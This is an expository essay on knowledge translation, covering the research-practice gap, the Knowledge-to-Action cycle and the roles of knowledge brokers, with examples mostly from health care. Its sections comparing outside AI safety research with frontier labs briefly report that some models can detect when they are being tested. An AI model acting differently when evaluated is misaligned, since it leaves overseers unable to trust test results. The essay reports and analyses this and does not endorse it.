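# Knowledge brokers, boundary spanners and the Knowledge-to-Action cycle

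## The gap between research and practice, and the people who work across it

Knowledge translation is the work of getting research findings used in practice and in decisions. Researchers and the people who could use their results mostly work for different organisations and to different deadlines, and a sound result can sit in a journal for years without changing what anyone does. Many fields have tried to address this by having people work between the two groups. A knowledge broker is, broadly, a person or group working between researchers and users to help evidence inform decisions. A boundary spanner belongs to one organisation and has work or ties that connect it with another. Most controlled trials of these roles come from health care, where a common guide is the Knowledge-to-Action (KTA) framework, Ian Graham and colleagues' 2006 model of the path from finding to practice.

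The field's terminology is inconsistent. Canadians speak of knowledge translation, Europeans more often of implementation science, and Americans of dissemination or research use. By 2009, a group at McMaster University trying to build a search filter for the subject had found more than 90 terms. In *Knowledge translation is the use of knowledge in health care decision making*, Straus, Tetroe and Graham (2011) note that most of these terms share a move beyond circulating knowledge to using it. On their account, decision-makers have to be aware of research evidence, able to access it and able to use it, and publication secures at best the first two.

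### How large the gap is

In the best-known measurement of this gap, *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), McGlynn, Asch and colleagues telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 American metropolitan areas and obtained their medical records for the previous two years. Physicians at RAND, an American research institute, had drawn 439 indicators of good care from national guidelines and the medical literature, covering 30 conditions as well as prevention, and panels of specialists had rated each one for validity. For example, a patient having a hip repaired should get antibiotics on the day of surgery, and a doctor should not prescribe long bed rest for acute back pain. Nurses then reviewed the charts and counted how often an indicator applied to each patient and how often the patient received that care. Overall, the 6,712 participants received 54.9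 per cent of the recommended care.

American adults received a little over half of the care that the medical profession recommended. The share was about the same for preventive, acute and chronic care, but it varied widely by condition, from 78.7 per cent for cataract to 10.5 per cent for alcohol dependence.

The figure has limitations. Only 37 per cent of eligible adults were included in the analysis, though the team adjusted for observed differences between participants and non-participants. Interviews supplemented the charts for just 22 of the 439 indicators, so care that a doctor gave but didn't record would mostly have counted as missing. The study also measured the gap between recommended and delivered care whatever its cause, which includes forgetfulness as well as research that never reached doctors.

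Still, later work gives little sign that the gap closes by itself. *A randomized matched-pairs study of feasibility, acceptability, and effectiveness of systems consultation*, a 2018 trial report on opioid prescribing, puts the American rate at about 55 per cent and describes it as relatively stable since 2003. In Australia, Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024), in *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, checked the 2021 records of 294 residents in 25 facilities against 236 indicators. They estimated adherence at 53.2 per cent overall and 12.2 per cent for depression. All 25 facilities were in South Australia and none had a private operator. The patients and indicators also differ from the American ones, so the similarity of the two totals is probably a coincidence, but the low level of both is harder to dismiss.

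Managers and officials are no better than clinicians at using research. Straus and colleagues cite a study of eight Canadian health-policy processes in which policy-makers used citable research in at least one stage of only four processes, and in every stage of only one.

### What counts as uptake

Uptake means a measurable change in what practitioners do because of research, as distinct from their reading the research or approving of it.

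The distinction matters because intermediate steps are much easier to count than uptake. *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) separates several of these steps. Diffusion spreads information but leaves practitioners to act on it unaided. Dissemination is a more active effort to improve their knowledge or skills. Implementation adds strategies for overcoming barriers, and adoption is a practitioner's decision to change. A doctor can attend many briefings and sincerely decide to change but go on prescribing as before, in which case there has been no uptake.

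It is also hard to show that practice changed because of research. Practice changes for many reasons, including new drugs, new payment rules and staff turnover. Researchers need a comparison group to show that a finding, or a person employed to promote it, caused a change, because a before-and-after comparison in one hospital cannot rule out these other causes.

More uptake is not always better, because a skilled intermediary will spread a wrong finding as efficiently as a right one. Straus and colleagues warn against assuming that all knowledge must be turned into action, and want a mature and valid evidence base before anyone spends heavily on spreading a result.

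### Three obstacles

Publishing research does little to change practice. Cabana and colleagues collected 76 articles containing 120 surveys of doctors and sorted the reasons for not following guidelines into gaps in knowledge, attitudes, and external barriers. For judging what an intermediary might do, it is more useful to sort the same reasons by whether the user lacks knowledge of the finding, the ability to apply it, or a reason to apply it. The two schemes only partly overlap. For example, a procedure that no insurer pays for is an external barrier in the Cabana scheme, but in the second scheme the doctor lacks a reason to perform it.

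In 36 of the 46 surveys that measured awareness of a guideline, at least a tenth of the doctors had not heard of it. Doctors may also know that a guideline exists without knowing its contents. In the median survey of familiarity, 56.5 per cent of doctors were unfamiliar with the contents, though this is a harsh measure because the reviewers scored each survey by the question that the most doctors got wrong.

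Some doctors cannot follow clinical advice because they doubt their own skill, and others because they lack time, staff or equipment. Sometimes the advice does not suit the place where they work. The Dutch national guideline for general practitioners on urinary tract infection, for example, recommended the dipslide test, which did not suit the out-of-hours services where many patients turned up.

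The lack of a reason to act is the most varied of the three obstacles. A doctor may dispute the evidence or think it irrelevant to patients with several illnesses at once. In the median survey that asked about each reason, 26 per cent did not expect the recommended action to help, and 42 per cent named the inertia of existing habits. Fear of malpractice suits and lack of payment also belong in this category. These medians are a poor basis for ranking the obstacles, because 70 of the 120 surveys asked about only one type of barrier and different surveys covered different guidelines.

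In *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?*, Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues (2009) asked 30 Dutch general practitioners, in six focus groups, what kept them from following each of 56 recommendations from 12 national guidelines. The Dutch college of general practitioners already promoted its guidelines extensively. It issued two-page summaries, electronic decision tools and patient leaflets, and doctors could earn training credit only from courses built on its guidelines. Even so, general practitioners departed from the guidelines in about a third of their prescribing.

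The focus groups reported gaps in knowledge for 46 per cent of the recommendations, problems of attitude for 91 per cent and external barriers for 82 per cent. Outright disagreement came up for 68 per cent, usually because participants thought the advice did not apply to their patients. There were only thirty volunteers, and the percentages count recommendations rather than doctors, so they show how widely an obstacle occurs but not how many people it stops. But the pattern makes sense, because where somebody has already made an effort to inform people, most of the remaining obstacles are not gaps in knowledge. *A scoping review of theories used to investigate clinician adherence* likewise found that the barriers in its studies most often concerned the clinician's surroundings and resources, such as crowded schedules and missing equipment.

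An intermediary could fairly easily remedy ignorance of the research, but so could a decent newsletter, and a salaried person has to achieve more than that to be worth the money. An intermediary could only partly remedy an inability to apply the research. Someone who knows both the research and the clinic can teach a skill or adapt a recommendation to suit the night service, but cannot hire nurses or lengthen an appointment.

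Knowledge brokers are likely to help most where people lack information or skill, and least where following the research would leave people worse off and ignoring it has no consequences for them. If a doctor rejects a finding after misreading it, a conversation with a broker may settle the matter. If the doctor is right that the finding does not fit, the broker can take that objection back to the researchers, which a journal article cannot do. But brokers seldom have authority over the payment rules and legal liability that can discourage doctors from using research.

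### Extension agents, linkage agents, gatekeepers and brokers

People did this work long before they were called "brokers". Agricultural extension is usually seen as the forerunner. In the United States, the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 provided federal funding for agents who took the results of agricultural colleges to farmers, county by county. At first, knowledge moved mostly one way, from research stations to farmers. *Advances in Knowledge Brokering in the Agricultural Sector* (2012) describes how extension has since moved towards "innovation brokering", in which agents connect many parties and increasing the uptake of research is only part of their job.

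Ronald Havelock of the University of Michigan brought the idea into education. His linkage agents were meant to connect people with research knowledge to people with practical problems. According to *Brokerage and the Research–Practice Gap* (2021), Havelock and colleagues wrote an influential report in 1969 in which they assigned responsibility for dissemination jointly to universities and brokering agencies. They regarded the later spread and use of research within schools as a largely natural process that still needed support. The federal government responded with several large experiments built on state and local bodies and on ERIC, its library of education research. The first, the Pilot State Dissemination Project, ran from 1969 to 1972.

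Research on engineers identified a rather different kind of intermediary. Allen and Cohen (1968), in *Information flow in R & D laboratories*, studied how technical information moves in industrial research, and over the next decade Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended the work to some of the largest American corporations. Allen found that most engineers had little direct contact with outside sources. News of developments elsewhere reached them in two steps, through a few colleagues who followed work outside the laboratory and passed on what they learned. Allen called these colleagues technological gatekeepers, and their role depended on their position in the laboratory's network of contacts.

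Nobody had appointed the gatekeepers. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe them as among the organisation's best technical performers, usually first-level supervisors or below, known to everyone, and impossible for management to create. The last point is a problem for anyone who wants to fund a broker. If colleagues listen to a gatekeeper because of years of good engineering, a newcomer with the job title but not the record may get no hearing.

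Canadian health care took the opposite approach. *CHSRF at Forefront of Knowledge Brokering* (2004), a column about the Canadian Health Services Research Foundation, traces the foundation's commitment to knowledge transfer to its creation in 1997. In 2002 the foundation held seven regional meetings on brokering and drew on about 200 experts. Its report *The Theory and Practice of Knowledge Brokering in Canada's Health System* (2003) presents the results and a review of the literature. A programme to support brokering inside health organisations followed. According to NCCMT, a Canadian centre for research methods in public health, the programme aimed to encourage structures, processes or people that link researchers with decision-makers, and to increase the appropriate use of high-quality research. Only the second objective concerns uptake, so a programme can meet the first by holding meetings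 and forming relationships without changing practice.

### Outside safety researchers and frontier labs

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence has a similar divide. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside safety researchers study the safety of AI systems without working for the labs that build them, and may be based at universities, non-profits, specialist evaluation groups or government institutes. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 70.9 per cent worked in academia, although they recruited mainly through one conference and did not survey the whole field. Their interviews point to industry's advantage in research talent and in data on how people use deployed models. A lab also controls its models,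 including unreleased versions, along with the training data and the working hours of the engineers who could build a finding into the next model. Outsiders can test the public product and experiment on models whose weights anyone may download, but they cannot retrain the lab's own. The comparison with medicine is weaker here, because a doctor who reads a convincing trial can usually prescribe the drug the next morning, whereas an outside safety finding changes nothing in a lab's model until someone inside decides to spend time on it. However, there are only a few frontier labs, and one decision at one of them can change a product that millions of people use.

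No one has audited the labs' practice as McGlynn and colleagues audited medical charts. The closest equivalent is an expert judgement, the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries after a meeting in May of that year. It calls for standards and policy to close the gap "between the state of the art and the state of practice". It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. On child safety and image-based abuse, for instance, it describes the science as comparatively mature and attributes the difficulty to standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. Other areas are less ready for translation. The Consensus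 calls AI evaluation an immature field, partly because some models can now detect when they are being tested. It gives no adoption rates and does not compare individual labs. But staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the contributors, so the labs probably know about the methods. If incentives are the main obstacle, as the Consensus suggests, brokers are less able to remove it than any other.

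## The Knowledge-to-Action cycle, phase by phase

In *Lost in Knowledge Translation*, Graham, Logan and colleagues (2006) introduced the KTA framework and tried to bring some order to the field's vocabulary. They preferred "action" to "practice" because policy-makers, patients and the public, as well as practitioners, use research. The framework is a diagram with a few pages of explanation. A funnel in the centre represents the creation of knowledge, and the ring around it, the action cycle, shows the phases through which people apply that knowledge.

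### The funnel

Individual studies enter at the wide end of the funnel, a stage that Graham and colleagues call knowledge inquiry. They compare these studies to diamonds in the rough. A doctor who acted on each study as it appeared would act on many wrong conclusions. Graham and colleagues cite an analysis of research on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999, which found that by 2000 only 60 per cent of the conclusions still held, while 19 per cent were obsolete and 21 per cent were false.

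In the next stage, synthesis, reviewers collect the studies on one question, judge their quality by explicit and repeatable methods, and combine the results. They discard weak studies and estimate what the evidence as a whole supports. The synthesis usually omits some detail about where each study took place and with which patients.

The narrow end of the funnel holds tools such as guidelines, decision aids and care pathways. Their makers strip out most of the remaining technical detail and add a clear recommendation in a form a busy person can use. *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice* (Field, Booth and colleagues, 2014) describes an osteoarthritis project that went through all three stages. The project ended with one-page summaries and decision aids, and expressed the benefits and harms of treatment as numbers out of 100 people.

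Research becomes easier to use but harder to check as it moves down the funnel. A clinician reading a one-line recommendation cannot see whether the trials behind it included patients like their own. When the Dutch general practitioners disagreed with their guidelines, it was usually for this reason. Graham and colleagues suggest that researchers tailor their work at every stage, which they can do by studying questions that users have raised, wording the results for each audience and choosing a channel that will reach it. An intermediary can help with all of this and take over much of the synthesis and tool-making without any authority in the organisation that will use the result.

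### Where the seven phases came from

Graham and colleagues took the action cycle from their review of planned-action theories, which set out how to deliberately bring about change in a group, whereas other theories only explain how change happens. By 2006, with the review still under way, they had found more than 60 planned-action theories and frameworks. The finished review, *Some theoretical underpinnings of knowledge translation* (2007), included 31. Graham and Tetroe report in *Planned Action Theories* that two reviewers extracted data from 78 articles, and that the team broke each theory into its components and sorted these into ten steps.

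The 2006 paper lists eight phases, and its diagram merges two of them to give the usual seven. The table below shows these phases and the number of theories that contained each step. The ten-step list has no step called monitoring, so the table uses the nearest equivalent, finding out whether and how people use an innovation.

| Phase | What it starts from | What it produces | Theories with this step (of 31) |
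|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem and select knowledge | A complaint, an audit or a new guideline | A defined gap in practice, and research fit to close it | 19 for the problem, 21 for the evidence |
| Adapt to the local context | The selected research | A version that suits the setting | 11 |
| Assess barriers | The adapted version and its intended users | A list of obstacles and supports | 18 |
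| Select, tailor and implement interventions | The list of obstacles | Training, reminders, equipment or other measures that match them | 26 for selecting, 22 for implementing |
| Monitor use | A change under way | A measure of who uses the research, and how | 19 |
| Evaluate outcomes | Evidence of use | An estimate of the effect on patients, staff and services | 20 |
| Sustain use | A change worth keeping | Continued use, or a return to an earlier phase | 11 |

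The counts show which steps people who plan change have thought worth writing down, so the cycle is a reasonable guard against forgetting one. In *Developing a framework for transferring knowledge into action*, Ward, House and Hamer (2009) analysed 28 models, some of them by the same people, and arrived at five components that largely overlap with the cycle's steps, so the list is not just a product of one team's method.

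The 31 theories do not establish that each phase is necessary, or that a project which completes them all will raise uptake. No theory contained every step, no step appeared in all the theories, and 20 theories left out adaptation altogether. The theories are also not independent of one another, because most came from reading the existing literature and one was an earlier model by Graham and Logan themselves. Most importantly, no one had tested 21 of them empirically. Graham and Tetroe credit the Graham and Logan model with "face and content validity" on the basis of unpublished studies and projects, but this means roughly that it looked sensible and complete to its users.

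### One project through the cycle

Field and colleagues' review includes a Canadian attempt to get physiotherapists to use four tools for assessing movement in children with cerebral palsy. One tool sorts children into five levels of severity. Two are versions of a motor skills test, with 88 and 66 items. The fourth is a set of growth curves for predicting how a child's movement will develop. Russell, Rivard and colleagues (*Using knowledge brokers to facilitate the uptake of pediatric measurement tools*, 2010) recruited 25 physiotherapists as knowledge brokers in 28 children's rehabilitation organisations, three of whom also covered a second site. Each broker had two hours a week for six months to help colleagues with the tools, and 122 of them joined the study.

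A project can begin the first phase when staff notice a problem and look for research on it, or when they come across a guideline and ask whether their practice falls short. The Canadian project began with the research. CanChild, a centre at McMaster University, had developed the tools, and its researchers wanted therapists to use them. They suspected a gap because a survey had found that therapists' practice varied widely in relation to guidelines for young children with cerebral palsy, and a Dutch study had found that journal articles and web summaries made therapists aware of such measures but did not get them to use the measures.

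People typically fail at this point by starting with a favourite solution and then looking for a problem. Ward and colleagues found that in every model with a problem-identification stage, the problem came from users rather than researchers. In Canada the people who chose the tools had largely built them, and three of the paper's authors received royalties from the test manual, though two put theirs into a research account. These ties don't make the tools bad (the paper describes the tools as the international gold standard), but such ties are a reason to want a broker who can tell researchers that the clinic's real problem is a different one. Only managers can decide that a problem deserves staff time. The team approached 35 organisations, and 28 took part.

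For the second phase, adaptation, the team sent each broker a manual, training discs, key articles, plain summaries and case scenarios, and posted slides that brokers could rewrite for their own colleagues. The tools themselves stayed the same, because a standardised test is little use for comparison if each clinic changes the items. Graham and colleagues repeat the remark that people do not use research as a ready-made tool, like a can opener. Adaptation fails when someone applies advice in a place it does not suit, as with the dipslide test in Dutch night services, or when local staff change so much that they lose the effective part. A broker who works in the clinic and can ring the researchers is well placed to avoid both problems. Managers have to approve any change to the clinic's official procedures.

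Before their first workshop, the brokers filled in a questionnaire about barriers and supports relating to the organisation and its resources, the therapists, the tools, and the children and their families. Such assessments often miss obstacles because people mention the ones they think they can change. Field and colleagues closely examined ten projects, nine of which assessed barriers, and those related to knowledge came up most. They suspect that organisational barriers seemed too distant or too difficult to mention. They single out the Canadian questionnaire as an exception, but even there an important obstacle emerged only through the study itself. Therapists found it hard to tell parents what a severity level or a growth curve meant for their child without taking away hope. A broker can uncover and help with a problem like that, but if the broker finds that therapists have no time for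 a 45-minute test, only a manager can cut their caseload.

The fourth phase matches interventions to these barriers. Graham and colleagues suggest outreach visits and interactive teaching when the barrier is knowledge, attitudes or skill. When the barrier is how a service runs, they suggest reminders, redesigned records, new equipment, and changes to staffing or pay. Managers control most of these changes, which may be one reason projects so often settle for teaching. Education was the most common strategy among Field and colleagues' ten projects, although the limited evidence they cite favours reminders and decision aids at the moment of decision. According to *Trends in guideline implementation*, an earlier review by the same team found that people putting guidelines into practice had not used the processes known to improve uptake when selecting and tailoring their interventions.

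The Canadian brokers chose their own methods. *Knowledge Broker Study Report* (Russell, Rivard and colleagues, 2009) lists formal teaching sessions, group discussions of difficult cases, one-to-one case reviews, resource binders and talks with administrators. Every broker on site met colleagues face to face at least once a month, and some did so ten times. A research coordinator who had used the tools in her own clinical work answered the brokers' questions and put them in touch with one another. Managers released the brokers from other duties, and the study paid for the time. Therapists were more likely to use the severity classification where the organisation valued research and supervisors expected staff to use it, but the study found no such association for the other three tools.

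Monitoring knowledge use requires deciding what counts as use. Graham and colleagues distinguish conceptual use, which changes what people know or think, from instrumental use, which changes what they do. They add strategic use, in which someone uses research to pursue power or profit. Only instrumental use amounts to uptake, and the most common mistake is to measure only conceptual use. For example, in a project to prevent spina bifida in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 142 women answered questions before and after an educational video. They knew more afterwards, but the questionnaires could not show whether any of them later took folic acid.

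Russell and colleagues surveyed therapists about their familiarity and use at the start and after six, 12 and 18 months. In Ontario, the share of therapists who reported using the 66-item test rose from 49 to 81 per cent over the six months of brokering. In Alberta and British Columbia it rose from 22 to 66 per cent, and use of the growth curves rose from 8 to 54 per cent. Use of the older 88-item test did not rise significantly, perhaps because therapists new to the tests went straight to the shorter one.

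These are large changes, but the study had no control group and relied on therapists' reports of their own practice. Russell and colleagues point out that the tools had been available for years through journals and workshops without becoming routine, so the brokers probably had something to do with a jump within six months. This is a good reason to doubt that practice was improving anyway, but a weaker response to the worry that willing participants will report what a friendly research team hopes to hear. An audit of patient records would have helped. Russell and colleagues cite a mental health trial in which two groups reported the same use of a measure while their charts showed a difference. Brokers can run a survey themselves, but an audit requires access to records, which managers control.

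In the sixth phase, a team evaluates whether using the research benefited anyone. This phase fails when the team treats use itself as success. The Canadian project did not measure outcomes for children. Its plan combined monitoring and evaluation in one phase, and both consisted of surveys and interviews with staff. Field and colleagues still credit the project with evaluating outcomes, which seems generous, though outcomes are hard to trace here because a better assessment helps a child only if it leads to better treatment. They recommend that teams choose their outcome measures when they choose their interventions. A broker can press for this, but managers hold the patient data and will decide whether the benefit was worth the cost.

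Changes often fade when the project money runs out. In Canada, the payments for brokers' time stopped after six months, but a year later the reported gains had held among the 95 therapists who still answered the survey. The brokers' role was less secure. For *Knowledge Brokering in Children's Rehabilitation Organizations* (2011), Cameron, Russell and colleagues interviewed administrators at 27 of the facilities. The administrators liked the brokers, but named tight funding and a lack of evidence that brokering works as major barriers to keeping the role. In *Promoting the use of measurement tools in practice* (2010), the brokers described organisational commitment as crucial. Brokers can answer colleagues' questions out of goodwill for a while, but they cannot budget for the role themselves. Graham and colleagues advise assessing barriers again at this stage, because people may face different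 barriers to continuing than they did to starting.

### How often people use the framework

Field and colleagues examined whether people use the framework or merely cite it. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for works citing the 2006 paper up to mid-2013. The search returned 1,787 records, and removing duplicates and works in other languages left 1,057. (Elsewhere they give 470 unique citations and do not explain the difference.) They then excluded 911 records, including literature reviews, conceptual papers and reports of a single strategy such as one guideline. This left 146 papers whose authors reported some use of the framework.

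Of the 146 papers, 62 only cited the framework. In another 39, it had influenced the work in some unspecified way. Seventeen teams had modified it or combined it with another framework, and 18 said that it had shaped their design but gave no examples. In only ten papers, or 7 per cent, did the framework guide the project's design, delivery and evaluation. Eight of these ten projects were Canadian, which is unsurprising because Canada's main health research funder had adopted the framework. All ten teams reported at least five of the seven action phases, but none reported every part of both the funnel and the cycle.

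The true figure for serious use may be somewhat higher, because Field and colleagues could judge only what papers reported, and a team may follow a framework closely without describing it phase by phase. One researcher did most of the screening, and the review may have missed some French-Canadian work because it was restricted to English. Field and colleagues also did not assess how rigorous the ten projects were, so they could not conclude whether the projects succeeded.

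No later review seems to have repeated the count. The framework remains popular, and *Process of use of evidence products*, a study of maternal and child health staff in Ghana, calls it one of the most highly cited in the literature. But reviewers now often use its phases to sort other people's studies. *A scoping review of how behavioural theories, models and frameworks*, which examined their use in clinical trials, assigned 40 of its 96 studies to identifying problems, 28 to assessing barriers and 28 to interventions. In *Trainee-led research using an integrated knowledge translation or other research partnership approaches*, 34 studies dealt with adaptation and one with sustaining use, while 14 papers fitted no phase.

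Individual projects still tend to use only part of the framework. In *The STAIR OF KNOWLEDGE*, a Swedish team working on falls and pressure ulcers in nursing homes applied the first four phases while developing its intervention. The Wales COVID-19 Evidence Centre adopted the whole cycle, but *Knowledge mobilisation of rapid evidence reviews* reports that short deadlines and the large number of reviews limited what staff could do in some phases.

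### Is it only a checklist?

The action cycle is largely a checklist and predicts little. The diagram doesn't show how much a barrier assessment will increase uptake, or when a team would do better to skip a phase. Ward and colleagues regarded the KTA framework as an exception among largely untested models because researchers had tried using it to plan and evaluate projects. But the test they cite is a single case study of mentoring for clinical researchers, which Graham co-authored. Ward and colleagues also considered the framework's adequacy as an explanation largely unknown.

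Field and colleagues defend the framework by arguing that a conceptual framework is broad and descriptive, and that testable hypotheses belong to narrower theories and models. Graham and Tetroe add that planners can draw on many such theories within each phase, for example by using one from psychology to assess barriers. This defence is reasonable but slightly awkward, because the framework was built from planned-action theories, which Graham and Tetroe define partly by their power to predict how a setting will respond to change.

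A checklist is still useful if people often forget what is on it, and the evidence suggests they do. Sustaining use was the least reported phase across Field and colleagues' ten projects, and several teams had only plans for evaluating outcomes. Testing whether remembering these phases raises uptake would require comparing projects planned with the framework against similar projects planned without it, and Field and colleagues had no such comparison.

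### Does it need finished knowledge?

In the diagram, knowledge moves down the funnel until it is ready to use, and then people apply it. Ward and colleagues criticise research on uptake for treating knowledge and the settings where it is used as uniform, because users rework ideas as they adopt them. They class the KTA framework as a cyclical model, in which one step still leads to the next, and prefer models whose parts can occur in any order.

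Graham and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They count experience as knowledge alongside research, allow phases to overlap or run at the same time, and describe local research as part of every phase. They also allow researchers and users to work together from start to finish. Their text is much more flexible than their diagram. Even so, people who use the framework have mostly worked from existing knowledge. Only two of Field and colleagues' ten projects reported every stage of the funnel, and the Canadian physiotherapists received tools that researchers had been developing and validating for 20 years.

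The objection is stronger in AI safety, where less of the research has reached the narrow end of the funnel. The Singapore Consensus judged AI evaluation to be immature, so a broker who brought a result to a frontier lab might well have only a single study of a model that the lab was about to replace. The broker would have fewer finished tools to adapt and more reason to take the lab's questions and objections back to the researchers. As in the Canadian clinics, only managers could give staff time to act on a finding, or open the internal records needed to check whether staff had acted on it.

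## What a knowledge broker does

The physiotherapists in the Canadian project taught colleagues, asked researchers questions and talked to administrators, and the project called all of this brokering. Other projects call people brokers when they mainly write summaries or organise meetings. To find out whether brokers raise uptake, researchers therefore need to define who counts as a broker.

### Three jobs and a rule

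Cross, Haines and colleagues (2023) define a knowledge broker as an intermediary, either a person or a group, who supports knowledge translation by filling at least two of three roles: knowledge manager, linkage agent and capacity builder. They used this definition to decide which studies to include in their systematic review, *Roles and effectiveness of knowledge brokers for translating clinical practice guidelines*.

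A knowledge manager finds research and puts it into a form that suits its users. They may turn a clinician's question into one that a literature search can answer, then judge the quality of the results. They can also adapt general advice to a particular workplace. For example, brokers in one project turned patient safety recommendations into departmental procedures.

A broker acting as a linkage agent connects people. The broker may find and introduce researchers and officials who are working on the same problem, or help the two sides agree on what a joint project will study and deliver.

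A capacity builder teaches users to apply evidence themselves. Brokers do this by running workshops on how to tell a sound study from a weak one. Cross and colleagues also count audit and feedback as capacity building, in which the broker compares staff practice with a guideline and reports the results to them.

Most of these examples come from *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers* (Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues, 2015), which collected 29 reports of 22 brokering studies in health and grouped the brokers' tasks into ten activities. *Knowledge brokering* (Ward, House and Hamer, 2009) had already described the three jobs as different approaches in the literature, each with its own idea of what brokering is for. Bornbaum and colleagues found that in practice the jobs overlapped and brokers mixed them to suit the project. Cross and colleagues' rule makes this mixture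 the defining feature of the role.

### Opinion leaders, champions and other neighbours

Cross and colleagues adopted the rule to separate brokers from people who do only one of the jobs. The table shows where they place four similar roles. They do not place facilitators, so the last row is an interpretation.

| Role | What the person usually does | Job | What would make the person a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
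| Opinion leader | Influences colleagues who respect their judgement | Linkage agent | Also supplying evidence or teaching |
| Champion | Promotes a particular change in their own organisation | Linkage agent | Also supplying evidence or teaching |
| Academic detailer | Visits clinicians to brief them on the evidence | Capacity builder | Also writing the material, or connecting clinicians with researchers |
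| Guideline writer | Turns evidence into recommendations | Knowledge manager | Also training the people who will use them |
| Facilitator | Helps a team plan and carry out a change | Capacity builder, if the change rests on research | Also finding the research or bringing in outside experts |

Facilitators are the hardest to distinguish from brokers because much of their daily work is the same. But a broker's work must involve passing on research, while a facilitator can help a ward reorganise its shifts without doing so. The label "linkage agent" fits opinion leaders only loosely, since they may influence colleagues by example without introducing people to each other.

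Job titles do not reliably identify knowledge brokers. Of the 16 studies that met Cross and colleagues' rule, only one used the term "knowledge broker", while seven used "local opinion leader". In two American studies, nurses called local opinion leaders qualified as brokers because they wrote reference material for their colleagues and taught them to use it. In two others, a pharmacist called an academic detailer qualified by writing and distributing guides as well as teaching.

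The rule also sets no minimum for how much of each job a person must do, or how well, so a doctor who writes one leaflet and gives one talk about it could meet it.

### Three hard cases

A newsletter editor who picks out new research and summarises it for clinicians is a knowledge manager, but not a broker. Bornbaum and colleagues found brokers producing newsletters, but those brokers had other duties too. The editor would become a broker by also training readers to judge studies, for example, or by putting a reader with a problem in touch with a researcher who works on it. The definition concerns only what people do, not whether it works, so a good newsletter could easily change more practice than a bad broker.

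A consultant hired by one side can be a broker. Bornbaum and colleagues include outside contractors as well as employees, and a consultant whom a hospital pays to find evidence and train its staff does two of a broker's jobs. Requiring neutrality would exclude most brokers, because they work for either the users or the researchers. Payment can still distort the work. A hospital that has already chosen a new system may want studies that support its choice, and a consultant who supplies them is helping it to use research strategically, in Graham and colleagues' sense, rather than to make a better decision.

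The third case is a researcher who promotes only her own findings. She is more an advocate than a broker, even if she does a broker's jobs of writing plain summaries, bringing clinicians together and training them. The definition requires an intermediary, and Cross and colleagues describe brokers as moving knowledge between the people who create it and the people who use it, but she creates it herself. She also skips a large part of a knowledge manager's work, which is to look for all the relevant evidence, including evidence against her findings. Cross and colleagues do not discuss this case, and she would probably count as a broker if she brought clinicians a fair synthesis that happened to include her own studies.

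The distinction matters in AI safety. An outside researcher whose result a frontier lab ought to act on may have to present it herself because she has nobody to send. She may well persuade the lab, but the lab still has to find out for itself what the rest of the evidence supports.

### One broker, 30 health departments

Some of the most detailed accounts of the job come from Canadian public health departments. *A description of a knowledge broker role* (Dobbins, Robeson and colleagues, 2009) reports on the broker's work in a one-year randomised trial about promoting healthy body weight in children. One full-time broker served 30 English-speaking participants, each from a different department, and a second broker served six French-speaking participants for the equivalent of a day a week. The trial compared this service with cheaper ways of supplying research and found that the broker was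 not more effective overall.

The team looked for someone with a master's degree, some research experience, and practical experience of making decisions in public health. Their account covers the English-speaking broker, who began with a needs assessment of the participating manager or director from each department, asking about that person's authority, skills and attitude to research. She also asked whether the department had access to research databases, whether it had recently reorganised or lost staff, and which political priorities affected it. She reviewed the resulting plans halfway through the year and at the end.

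To keep up with new evidence, the broker subscribed to mailing lists, journal contents alerts and web feeds. She contacted each participant at least once a month and sent them systematic reviews, with short summaries that explained the implications for policy. Participants asked her whether the methods behind an article, a guideline or a programme evaluation were sound.

She offered every department a visit of one or two days. Sometimes she met only the participant, and sometimes a whole division of more than 100 staff. She joined planning meetings, helped staff work out what the evidence meant for their programmes and taught them to appraise studies. Many participants took her to see the communities they served. A single visit could include all three of a broker's jobs. Over the year she also ran three one-day regional workshops and a series of webinars. She encouraged managers to ask for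 the evidence behind their staff's recommendations, and gave presentations to senior managers and local councillors.

The broker spent 20 per cent of her time on workshops, webinars and similar teaching, and the other 80 per cent preparing for and dealing with participants. Preparation took 40 to 50 per cent early in the project but fell to 30 per cent as she and the participants became more skilled. A full-time post spread over 30 departments still leaves each only about eight working days a year, including preparation.

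Participants varied widely in how much they used the broker. About a third had contact with her very early, and they seemed to become more engaged and use her services more than those who met her later. Another 30 per cent had little or nothing to do with her. Dobbins and colleagues conclude that brokers should meet people early and preferably face to face. They noticed no difference between early users and the rest in their capacity to use evidence, which makes it less likely that the early users were simply more able. But people who reply promptly to a broker are probably keener than those who don't, whatever their skills.

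The team expected capacity building to take two or three months, but it took about six. In hindsight, they thought a broker would need several years and that several people from each department should have taken part. They also wished they had set up a network early, because departments across the country were struggling with similar questions and could have shared literature searches. The account relies on the daily journal of the broker, who co-wrote it, so it is better evidence of what she did than of how well it worked.

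The needs assessment would make this arrangement hard to copy at a frontier lab. The health departments had agreed to let an outsider ask about their staffing, resources and how they made decisions. A commercial lab may treat the same kind of information as confidential, and without it a broker can only guess what to offer.

### Two days a week for 22 months

A later project gave far more time to far fewer departments. Dobbins, Greco and colleagues (2019), in *A description of a tailored knowledge translation intervention delivered by knowledge brokers*, describe two brokers who worked with three departments in Ontario for up to 22 months. Each department received two days of a broker's time a week, or about 180 days in total. The brokers worked for McMaster University but spent part of the week in the departments.

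Their main task was to guide small teams of staff through rapid evidence reviews, which are quick but structured reviews of the research on a practical question. Each team defined its question, searched for studies, judged their quality and combined the results. It then considered whether the findings applied locally and whether the department should change what it was doing.

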